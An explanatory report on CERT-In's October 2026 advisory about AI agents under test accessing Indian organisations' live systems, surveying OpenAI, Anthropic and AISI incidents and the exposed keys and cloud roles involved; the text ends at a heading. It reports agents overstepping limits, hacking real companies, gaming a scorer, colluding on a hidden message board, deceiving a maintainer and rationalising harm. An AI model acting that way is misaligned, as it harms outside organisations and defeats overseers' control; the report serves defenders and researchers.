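# AI agents under test and the live systems of Indian organisations: CERT-In's October 2026 advisory

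## What India's cyber agency reported on 15 October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents, reported that AI agents had entered computer systems in everyday use at Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The agents were undergoing research and evaluation on the internet at the time, and they went beyond their tasks. None of the organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of the intrusions only because the companies behind the AI models told it. In the same document, the agency described a separate campaign in which criminals used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian targets for money.

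CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists the document as CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", with a severity rating of Critical. An attack vector is the route or means by which an attack arrives. The document opens with a short description, followed by four numbered items. The first two set out the two categories of incident, and the last two give CERT-In's own observations that agents work very fast and that the weaknesses they used were ordinary. A list of fixes follows. Press reports over the next two days drew on this one short text.

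CERT-In defined an AI agent as software "capable of autonomously planning work, issuing commands, invoking tools" and acting on the internet over long periods. In *When AI agents go rogue*, published two days before the advisory, Seth (2026) contrasted agents with chatbots, which wait for a question and answer it. An agent with a goal works out the steps itself. It runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next command, perhaps for hours, with nobody approving each step. Its tools are other programs, such as a web browser or a database client, so an agent that finds a password in a file can use it to log in.

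CERT-In left some other terms undefined. A model provider is a company that develops an AI model and runs it or offers it to others. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A live system is in real use and holds real data, unlike a copy or simulation set up for testing. CERT-In gave no indication that the owners of the live systems had agreed to take part in an evaluation.

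### CERT-In and its advisories

CERT-In has operated since January 2004. Digital India's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (ICERT)* page describes it as the "national nodal agency" for responding to computer security incidents. In Indian administration, a nodal agency coordinates other bodies' work on a subject. *Section 70B(4) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, on Indian Kanoon, lists CERT-In's statutory functions. It collects, analyses and shares information on cyber incidents, issues forecasts and alerts, takes emergency measures, and coordinates the response. It also publishes guidelines, advisories and notes on vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use.

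An advisory is a warning with advice, written for people who defend networks. According to Vikaspedia's *certin issues directions relating to information security practices*, CERT-In regularly issues advisories so that organisations and users can protect their data and equipment. An advisory is not an order or a finding of guilt, and CIAD-2026-0049 contains little of the detail expected in an investigation report.

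Much of what CERT-In publishes concerns flaws in particular products. A typical example from October 2026 is vulnerability note CIVN-2026-0531, on Mozilla's Firefox browser, which the engineering institute IIT Jodhpur reposted on its *Latest Alerts* page. In it, CERT-In names the affected versions (those before 158.0.1), lists what an attacker could do with the flaws, and tells users to update. If CERT-In numbers its notices in order, it had issued more than 500 vulnerability notes by that point in the year and only 49 advisories. Advisories can deal with products too. *Indian Govt Flags High-Risk Microsoft Vulnerabilities Across Office, Azure, Developer Tools* (Rahul M, 2025) described one covering a wide range of Microsoft software. CIAD-2026-0049 instead reports events that no single software update would have prevented.

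This makes the Critical rating harder to interpret than it looks. For software flaws, the Delhi government's *oem and technology providers guidelines* (2026) reserve the word for those that score between 9.0 and 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs to 10. Under those guidelines, a vendor should issue an emergency fix for a critical flaw in ordinary IT if attackers could probably exploit it with AI, and has five days to fix one reported through the usual channels. But these scores rate individual software flaws and don't obviously apply to a key that somebody left in a public file. CERT-In does not appear to have published a definition of Critical for advisories about incidents.

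CERT-In had issued an earlier warning about AI, CIAD-2026-0020, on 26 April 2026, and rated it high-severity. Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026) gives its title as "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", frontier AI being the most capable models of the day. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) summarised it as a warning that the newest models could find flaws, write the code to exploit them and run attacks in several stages with very little human help. By October CERT-In had incidents to report, and it gave the new advisory a higher rating. The incidents plausibly explain the rise, though CERT-In did not say so. The rating applies to the whole document, not to the agents under test alone, and CERT-In may have chosen it as much because of the criminals, who were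 doing damage within hours.

### Two categories of incident

CERT-In kept the two categories apart, and they differ in almost every respect that matters for assigning responsibility.

| | Agents under research and evaluation | Criminals using open-source agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | AI agents running on the models of unnamed providers | Unnamed attackers, with publicly available hacking frameworks built around AI |
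| Intent | None stated; the agents exceeded their task authorisation | Financial gain |
| What they did | Read business records, including personal data and confidential material | Scouted Indian systems, exploited weaknesses and broke in |
| How CERT-In learned of it | Voluntary disclosures by model providers after internal reviews | Its own threat hunting |

Task authorisation means the limits on what an agent may do on its assignment. Threat hunting means searching networks for signs of intrusion without waiting for an alarm. Anyone may download and alter the code of open-source software, which is why CERT-In could find many copies of the criminals' tools, some renamed, on servers in several countries.

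CERT-In also said that incidents had come to light through its forensic analysis of suspicious activity, but did not assign this analysis to either category. It can hardly be how the agency discovered the intrusions by test agents, since CERT-In wrote that the providers disclosed the incident "in every case". The analysis therefore probably relates to the criminal campaign, or was done after the disclosures to check them. CERT-In mentions no such check in its paragraph on the disclosed cases. It refers there to "recorded activity", and because the organisations had noticed nothing, the records were presumably the providers' own. If so, the public account of what the agents did in India is CERT-In's summary of what the AI companies reported.

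The agency did not describe the agents' assignments or say whether the tests were run by the providers themselves or by outside evaluators working with their models. It did not accuse anyone of sending an agent into an Indian organisation, and its statement that the agents exceeded their authorisation suggests that no one did. The statement does not specify when an agent first exceeded its authorisation. It may have done so by logging in with a credential it had found (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that its holder may enter), or only later, by opening records unrelated to its task.

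CERT-In opened the advisory by saying that it had observed incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent", which blurs the difference between the criminal campaign and the disclosed cases. The phrase is imprecise for the criminal campaign, because people picked the tools and wanted the money, as the agency wrote a sentence or two later. In the disclosed cases an AI agent did carry out the actions, but "attacker" ordinarily implies a wish to attack, and CERT-In offered no evidence of one. The term "attack vectors" in the title also fits the criminals' tools better than it fits a test that went beyond its intended limits.

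### What CERT-In left out

CERT-In did not name any provider, model or victim, or give the victims' sectors. A day later, The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) listed other details that CERT-In had left out: how many companies reported cases, how many organisations the agents had entered, whether anyone copied or kept the data, and whether the organisations had since been told what happened. CERT-In had also published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that let a defender recognise a particular intruder. It did not name the attackers or their tools in the criminal campaign.

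CERT-In also did not say when the agents entered the systems or when the providers found out, so outsiders cannot work out how long the intrusions went undetected. It wrote only that it had received the disclosures "recently".

The agency gave no figures. It wrote of "multiple voluntary disclosures" from "providers" about "organizations", which taken literally means at least two of each. Nobody can safely claim more than two, and even that could be too many, because writers sometimes use a plural to avoid pointing at a single company.

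CERT-In must have some of these facts and chose to hold them back, including which companies wrote to it and how many reports it holds. It may not know others, such as whether the data was kept, which is probably a question for the providers. The answer is less simple for an AI agent than for a person glancing at a screen, because the text of a record has to travel to wherever the model is running, and whoever runs a test will usually log the model's inputs and actions. An agent that only read a customer's file may therefore have left a copy of it in a company's test logs. This is an inference from how such systems generally work, and CERT-In did not comment on it.

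There are good reasons to leave out the names of providers and victims. A provider that expects to be named publicly may report less next time, and naming a victim whose keys are still in a public file could draw attention to them. The missing indicators are harder to justify in a document written for defenders. An Indian company that wants to know whether it was among the victims has nothing specific to look for in its logs, and the victims had failed to spot the access on their own. For the disclosed cases, CERT-In could have started by publishing the rough dates of the tests and the network addresses they ran from. This would not have required naming any victim, although the addresses might have identified the provider.

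### The wording and the headlines

CERT-In used two expressions for what the test agents did. It wrote of "unauthorized access" in the advisory's title and opening, but in the paragraph on the disclosures it wrote that the models had "reached" live systems. "Reached" is milder and may be the providers' own word, since that sentence relays what they had told the agency. "Unauthorized access" is the agency's description, and it fits better because the agents opened confidential records, while reaching a system could mean only getting a reply from it.

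Reuters used a stronger verb than CERT-In, writing that models under test "broke into" live systems. The phrase went into the headline of The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). Whether it is fair depends on what counts as breaking in. The agents used exposed credentials and connection settings, along with overly broad permissions on cloud services. "Broke into" suggests that they defeated some defence, but CERT-In described none that they had to defeat. "Firms" is also a guess, since the advisory says "organizations" and gives no sectors. Reuters also placed the news in a debate about how companies test models with advanced hacking abilities, but CERT-In did not say that the agents in India were being tested on hacking.

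The headline of The Express Tribune's *AI agents accessed Indian computer systems without authorisation* (2026), a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, is the closest to CERT-In's advisory. The summary line of Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) wrongly describes "most" of the companies as unaware of the breach, whereas CERT-In said that none of the affected organisations detected it. The same line describes AI models and agents as "targeting" those companies, which is right for the criminal campaign but, for the disclosed cases, implies that someone or something selected the victims. The Press Trust of India report, which The New Indian Express ran as *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), is a better place to start because it covers the two categories separately.

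Reuters, in The Straits Times, called the advisory India's first official account of this kind, after similar incidents elsewhere. CERT-In made no such claim, but it fits the record. The April advisory dealt with what AI could do, and as late as 13 October Seth described an intrusion by an AI agent in India as hypothetical, alongside a real one in Australia. A month later Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote of India's first disclosed cyber incident "carried out by an AI agent rather than a human". The word "disclosed" matters because earlier intrusions could easily have gone unnoticed by their victims. The singular "incident" is misleading, because CERT-In reported several.

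The advisory does not support calling this India's third such case or the "first multi-vendor breach". CERT-In numbered categories in the advisory but did not number incidents. More than one provider seems to have reported, but a multi-vendor breach would be a single event involving several companies' models, and CERT-In described separate disclosures without connecting them. The closest it came to a link was saying that agents had found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, and it did not say whether those agents came from one provider or several.

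## Why AI agents under test go beyond their assigned tasks

CERT-In gave no cause for what the agents did in India. The evidence on causes comes from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute published between July and September 2026 about other tests that went wrong that year. Agents in those tests faced tasks they could not finish by permitted means, often with instructions that didn't state the limits. Some treated real companies as parts of an exercise, and OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating. Any of these causes could have applied in India, but the public record doesn't show which did.

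### The course of a test run

Most of the documented cases began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a short piece of secret text, the flag, on a computer and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. A written prompt describes the scenario, and the agent runs commands from a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It works step by step until it has the flag, gives up or uses up its computing allowance.

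Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) includes a case that shows how a test run can go beyond its limits. The prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's own models, to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application, and didn't restrict where the model could look. The prompt also said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

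In one run, the model attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the made-up company and found the website of a real company with nearly the same name. Within another hundred actions, it had downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its first step outside the exercise looked much like the earlier ones because it was still looking for the same flag in much the same way, on a machine that happened to belong to somebody else. Nobody was watching the run live, so nobody stopped it at that point.

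An agent's network settings and any credentials it finds determine what it can reach, while the people who write the prompt set its assignment. Permission to enter a system must come from its owner, and a tester cannot give it on the owner's behalf. Opus 4.7 confused access, assignment and permission. When Anthropic later replayed the run and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time, usually reasoning that the exercise network led there and the names matched. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

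The same distinction applies to CERT-In's wording, where "exceeded their assigned task authorization" refers to the assignment and "unauthorized access" refers to the owner's permission. An agent could follow a carelessly written prompt exactly and still enter a system without permission. CERT-In reported that the agents in India had both exceeded their assignments and gained unauthorized access. This implies that the assignments had some limits, but not that anyone had explicitly told the agents what they were.

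### Why testers allow internet access

Model providers test a model's hacking ability before release to decide what safeguards it needs. They often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in public versions, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. An agent tested without internet access may also do worse than it would in real use, where it could look things up, download tools and use online services as a human attacker can. A provider that relied only on such tests could release a model with safeguards that are too weak.

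The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, deliberately gave agents access to the open internet. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that this was meant to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and let the agents download the tools they needed. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

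AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. Those controls are a reasonable compromise because an agent can download the tools it needs without being able to message strangers.

Deliberate internet access explains only some of the cases, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's test with the company's own, in which the models got online through a misconfiguration. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents off the internet. CERT-In's phrase for the Indian cases, "research and evaluation activity on the internet", could describe tests with either deliberate or accidental access.

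### Impossible tasks and the Hugging Face attack

The largest documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task required the agent to retrieve a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access, but they could install software from an internal store. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the store and use flaws in it to reach the internet. Over several days, they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

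Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual hacking filters.

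The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted the answers and stopped. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scoring program would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs with clues to how the scoring worked.

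OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the agents' behaviour, while Wijk and colleagues judged that learning about the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Both accounts say that agents were pursuing the score and kept going for days after they had the right flag.

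Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers could not always tell whether a flaw was exploitable, and they estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken in the intended way. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that agents went beyond their tasks because they were stuck, although agents with hopeless tasks also ran for longer and so had more time to find the board. OpenAI found that the agents most involved had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

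AISI's test partly supports this explanation. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the limits, and AISI thinks this probably encouraged them to go further. But agents also went beyond the limits in other runs, where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

At Hugging Face, the agents' influence on one another also mattered. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Agents often wrote in their chain of thought, the notes a model makes to itself before acting, that the attack was outside their assignment. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Another paused because it had no authorisation to harm real infrastructure,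 but carried on after taking a fellow agent's "GO" on the board as authorisation. OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part, some calling the attack unethical, but none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted the company.

Outsiders could check this account only to a limited extent. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators sometimes caught only later. The broad facts are well supported, because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. Claims about why a particular agent acted as it did are less certain.

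### What training may have contributed

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model finds an unintended way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, training can strengthen that behaviour too. A model trained this way might learn that it is usually worth trying to get around a restriction, because doing so often raised its score in training.

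OpenAI has direct evidence that something like this happened. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found rising rates of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools provided. Training then reinforced this conduct. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during the run. OpenAI concluded that the reinforcement may have contributed to what the model did in July. This remains uncertain because the company did not report training a second model without the cheating to see whether it behaved better.

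Anthropic looked for a similar cause and did not find one. In its worst case, a model explained away signs that its target was real. Anthropic found examples of such reasoning in training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more training exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour in a separate test.

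Outsiders have had little chance to examine why this happens. OpenAI's agreement with the METR team excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the motives behind them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so a fault in one company's training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

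### Mistaking a real system for a simulated one

Anthropic's cases raise a different possibility, that an agent attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three cases. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The four cases comprised seven runs, all in exercises supplied by the security company Irregular. In every case the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access.

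Anthropic's first explanation followed from that error. A model told that it is offline has some reason to think that anything it reaches is simulated, and testers make their simulations realistic. Anthropic therefore described the cases in July as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

In September it withdrew that explanation, largely because of a run by Claude Mythos 5. The model had planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional target to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It tried hard to open an account on the registry, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed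 the package, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model in the original run had clearly read it that way only about 1% of the time. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but seldom did so during an attack that depended on the system being fake. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and pairs it with recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

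An internal research model made a more forgivable error. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it searched for the target elsewhere and found the internet. It ran tests to check whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a full replica. It broke into outsiders' systems, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign in July. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping in the original run was mostly luck.

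Mistaken identity can't explain every case. Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but continued because it assumed the company had agreed to take part. It recognised that it was in a live system in all four of its runs, and did not stop any of them for that reason.

The September account is less flattering to Anthropic than the one it replaced, which makes it more credible. It still depends on the company's own analysis, in which AI models graded most of the answers. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its actions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

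### Instructions, permission and a way to stop

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases listed the systems that were in bounds. Similarly, nobody had "explicitly told" AISI's agents what they could not do on the internet, according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models already trained to behave well.

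Prompts can also lead agents beyond their assigned tasks. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* describes experiments in which agents' instructions included a note that the task was urgent. When the agents met obstacles such as an "access denied" message, they turned to hacking to finish the job. Irregular observed that designers often include such language because it makes agents more successful at their intended tasks. If so, the same language may also make agents less likely to accept a refusal.

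Anthropic tested how much it would have helped to give the model better information. It cut off the record of each of its incidents at a chosen point, changed the information the model had, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Change to the record | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical signs that the internet was real | Claude Mythos 5 | Went ahead about 45% of the time, much as it did without them |
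| A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | Claude Mythos 5 | Never went ahead by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| A reminder to touch only systems named in the task | Claude Mythos 5 | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| A record showing that the target was an established business | Claude Opus 4.7 | Engaged the company's site in about 67% of replays, against 69% with no change |
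| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Claude Opus 4.7 | Engaged the site in about 23% of replays, nearly always only to read |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | Claude Opus 4.7 | Never engaged the site |
| An offer to end a broken task without penalty | Internal research model | Ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target |

Hints that a target was real made little difference, but a plain statement about reality or permission made a large one. This supports the view that unclear instructions contributed to Anthropic's cases. The decay of the reminder is more troubling, because three turns is very little in a run of 2,000 actions. A rule that appears only in the opening prompt could lose much of its force long before the agent reaches a real system. The replays may exaggerate the problem, since each began in the middle of a run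 that had already gone wrong, and a model tends to continue what it is already doing.

The offer to stop was effective, but in Anthropic's fourth case the model had no working way to stop. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and issued the command to end it, but the command failed because the testers' software was misconfigured. The model tried to end the task seven more times. Between attempts it kept searching, entered an outside party's machine, and read one person's personal information. A working stop command would very likely have prevented this. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models in training for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely.

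### How often agents exceed their limits

Harmful trespass seems to be rare in ordinary tests. Anthropic's first review found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found a far higher rate, with 10 of 122 runs going out of bounds. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, about a fifth of its total. The nine were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI's agents also had open internet access and a hard task in every run, conditions that most runs in Anthropic's review probably lacked.

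Anthropic built a simulation of its own failures to measure how agents behave under bad conditions. The agent got a capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, and a realistic but fake internet to search. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, went out of bounds roughly 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still high for conduct that would be a crime in many countries if a person did it to a real company.

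It is unclear how far the 30% applies outside the laboratory. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this experiment. Mythos 5, however, made the same statement about the real internet, so the statement alone gives little assurance that a model's actions will be harmless.

After July, OpenAI ran a different comparison, of how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had neither, so the incidents may be a poor guide to how the same models behave in public products. The most hazardous versions of a model may be the ones under test, because they run with fewer protections and, in capture-the-flag exercises, are told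 to break into something.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Newspapers immediately described the behaviour as "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word to report OpenAI's disclosure, although in the statement she quoted, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it only "a significant security incident". The security writer Bruce Schneier prefers "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended, but he used the more familiar "rogue" in the headline of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

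"Rogue" can mean that an agent ignored a limit it knew about, or that it pursued ends of its own. The Hugging Face attack fits the first meaning well. The instructions told agents which flaw to use and warned that other approaches would fail, and before attacking an outside company, agents wrote that doing so was beyond their task. The attack fits the second meaning less well because, although some agents drifted from their own tasks to helping the group, the group was trying to get a passing score on the test OpenAI had set.

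Anthropic's cases are more varied. The early Opus 4.6 had no clear limit and tried eight times to quit, so "rogue" is unfair to it. Opus 4.7 had no clear limit either, but it knew that it was handling real people's data and never checked whether it was allowed to. In a human tester, that would count as gross negligence. Mythos 5 comes closest to being rogue, since it had stated for itself why publishing the package would be wrong. In AISI's test, nobody had forbidden the agents to deceive strangers. But when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to attribute to a gap in the instructions.

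It is too early to use the word for the Indian cases, because CERT-In did not say whether anyone had told the agents the limits of their authorisation, or whether their recorded reasoning showed any sign that they knew they had entered a real organisation's systems. A provider with the records of those runs could probably answer both questions.

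## How exposed credentials and loose cloud permissions let the agents in

The AI agents that model providers reported to CERT-In got into Indian systems by using keys and settings that the owners had left exposed, or cloud permissions that were too broad. CERT-In named three openings in these cases: application configuration, public code repositories and "permissive cloud service roles". All three arise in ordinary software work. Each lets an intruder pass as a legitimate user by presenting a valid key or making a request that the owner's settings allow.

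CERT-In's sentence about the openings is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that credentials were exposed in all three places, and The New Indian Express reported it that way. The Hacker News treated the cloud roles as a separate way in, which makes more sense because a role is a set of permissions, not a place where passwords are stored. The openings can also be combined, since a credential gives its holder access and the role attached to it determines how much the holder can read. CERT-In did not say how many cases involved each opening, or whether any agent had combined them.

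### Keys in application configuration

An application needs an address, an account name and a password to connect to a database. Developers usually keep these settings outside the program, in a configuration file or in variables on the server, so that the same program can run first on test data and later on real data. This is good practice as long as the settings stay on the organisation's own machines.

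A website can easily expose credentials to its visitors. Part of a modern web application runs in the visitor's browser, and the visitor can read anything the site sends there. Before a site goes live, a build tool packs the browser's part into a few large files and fills in settings. If somebody has set the tool up wrongly, it also copies in private settings, which can include credentials.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, analysed about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including cloud platforms and payment companies. Most of the exposures were in JavaScript, and 62% of those were in packed files. One company told the researchers that an add-on had copied every setting into its public files, even those the browser never used. At another, a developer had mistakenly given a private key a name beginning with "PUBLIC", so the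 packing tool included it in the public files. In such cases the original source code may contain no key, so a developer who checks it would find nothing wrong.

When a program presents a key, the service checks it against its records and lets the program in under the account's name. These keys are for software that runs unattended, so there is usually nobody to answer a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Owners can often restrict a key to certain network addresses, but if they don't, an AI agent with the key looks much the same at login as the company's own program.

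### Keys in public code repositories

A code repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. Many repositories are public so that others can use or improve the code. A developer in a hurry may type a password straight into the code to get something working, forget about it, and publish the password with the code.

Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 109 developers in 2021 for *Pushed by Accident* and found that 30.3% had encountered leaks of this kind. The share among all developers could be lower, because only 59 of the 5,310 users they invited from GitHub, the most popular code-sharing site, took part, and people who had encountered a leak may have been more likely to answer. Inexperience only partly explains these leaks, since GitHub itself once published one of its private keys in a public repository.

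An invented example shows why such mistakes are hard to undo. On Monday a wholesaler publishes a stock-keeping program in which a developer has left the key to the customer database. On Tuesday a colleague notices, deletes the line and publishes a new version. The current code is now clean, but the repository keeps its history so that developers can compare versions and go back to an earlier one, so Monday's version is still there with the key in it.

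The database still accepts Monday's key because it keeps its own list of accounts and keys, separate from the repository. Wiping the key from the repository's history would help a little, but other people may already have copied the repository, and the wholesaler cannot recall their copies. To block access with the key, an administrator has to revoke it by giving the stock-keeping program a new one, stored somewhere private, and setting the database to refuse the old one. Monday's version can then stay public because the key in it no longer works.

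Website owners often delete an exposed credential without disabling it. After Demir and colleagues warned the owners of the websites they studied, the number of exposed credentials fell by 50% in two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Nearly six months after the first warnings, 660 of an initial 1,175 still worked. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and would have found it hard to replace.

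El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, saw the same mistake in cloud storage that owners had left open to the public. They reported 160 leaks to the owners, who fixed 95. Some owners closed the storage but left the key valid.

### Cloud roles that grant too much

A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a cloud service grants to users or programs. A program that prints invoices might have a role that only lets it read the table of invoices. Writing such a narrow role takes effort because a large cloud platform has hundreds of services, each with its own list of possible actions. Developers can save time with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every action on a service, including all 106 on Amazon's main storage service.

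Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions held by 789 applications built for Amazon's cloud with those their code needed. Of these applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. On average, they held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Applications with wildcards raise that average so much that it doesn't represent the typical application well. The sample also came from open-source projects, which may differ from companies' internal systems.

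One of the applications they examined, a task manager, had excessive permissions even though it used no wildcard. Each of its five parts needed only one permission on a shared table, but the developers had given all five the same six permissions. As a result, the part that only had to list tasks could also delete them.

A carefully written role can also become too broad later. Cloud companies split old permissions into narrower ones, but customers seldom update their roles to use them. The companies also revise the ready-made roles they offer. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally gave the role for its support service permission to read stored files, when it had meant the service to see only descriptions of them.

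Once a cloud service has identified the caller, it looks up the caller's role and allows whatever the role permits. If the invoice program's role also covers personnel files, the program can read those too. Some roles apply even to anonymous visitors, so there is no identity to check. The Hacker News reports that CERT-In found such roles among the weaknesses behind the recent incidents, and that some let anonymous users change data as well as read it. CERT-In mentioned only reading in the disclosed cases, though some of the agents may have been able to do more.

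### How common exposed keys are and how long they last

The figure of 1,748 working keys is a minimum, because Demir and colleagues detected 557 types of credential but counted only those for the 14 services where they could safely confirm that a key worked. Indian sites made up 15.7% of the sites with exposed keys and 4.7% of all sites in the study. The choice of services may explain part of the difference, because 134 of the keys were for Razorpay, an Indian payments company. The United States was also over-represented, with 20.0% of the sites with exposed keys and 9.1% of all sites. After the warnings, Indian sites had the second-highest revocation rate, behind Italian sites.

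These keys had been public for 12 months on average, and the longest for five years, which was as far back as the researchers looked. El Yadmani and colleagues found 215 working credentials in open cloud storage. They cite an earlier study in which passwords and keys written into server set-up scripts had a median lifetime of 20 months. They also describe how the carmaker Toyota left the keys to a customer database in a public repository from December 2017 to September 2022, exposing the data of 296,019 customers.

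Vendors of security software publish much larger numbers. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 64% of the valid credentials it detected in 2022 were still valid four years later. Its chart of later years shows 77% for those detected in 2025. If the two groups are comparable, owners who don't revoke a key within about a year seldom revoke it later.

The company also counted about 23.8 million secrets, such as passwords and keys, in code made public on GitHub in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against treating this count as a census, because it depends on what the company's software recognises as a secret, and a detected key may never have worked. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. The academic studies are a safer guide to the scale and, like the company's research,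 they show that many owners leave exposed keys valid for years.

### The same credential in separate operations

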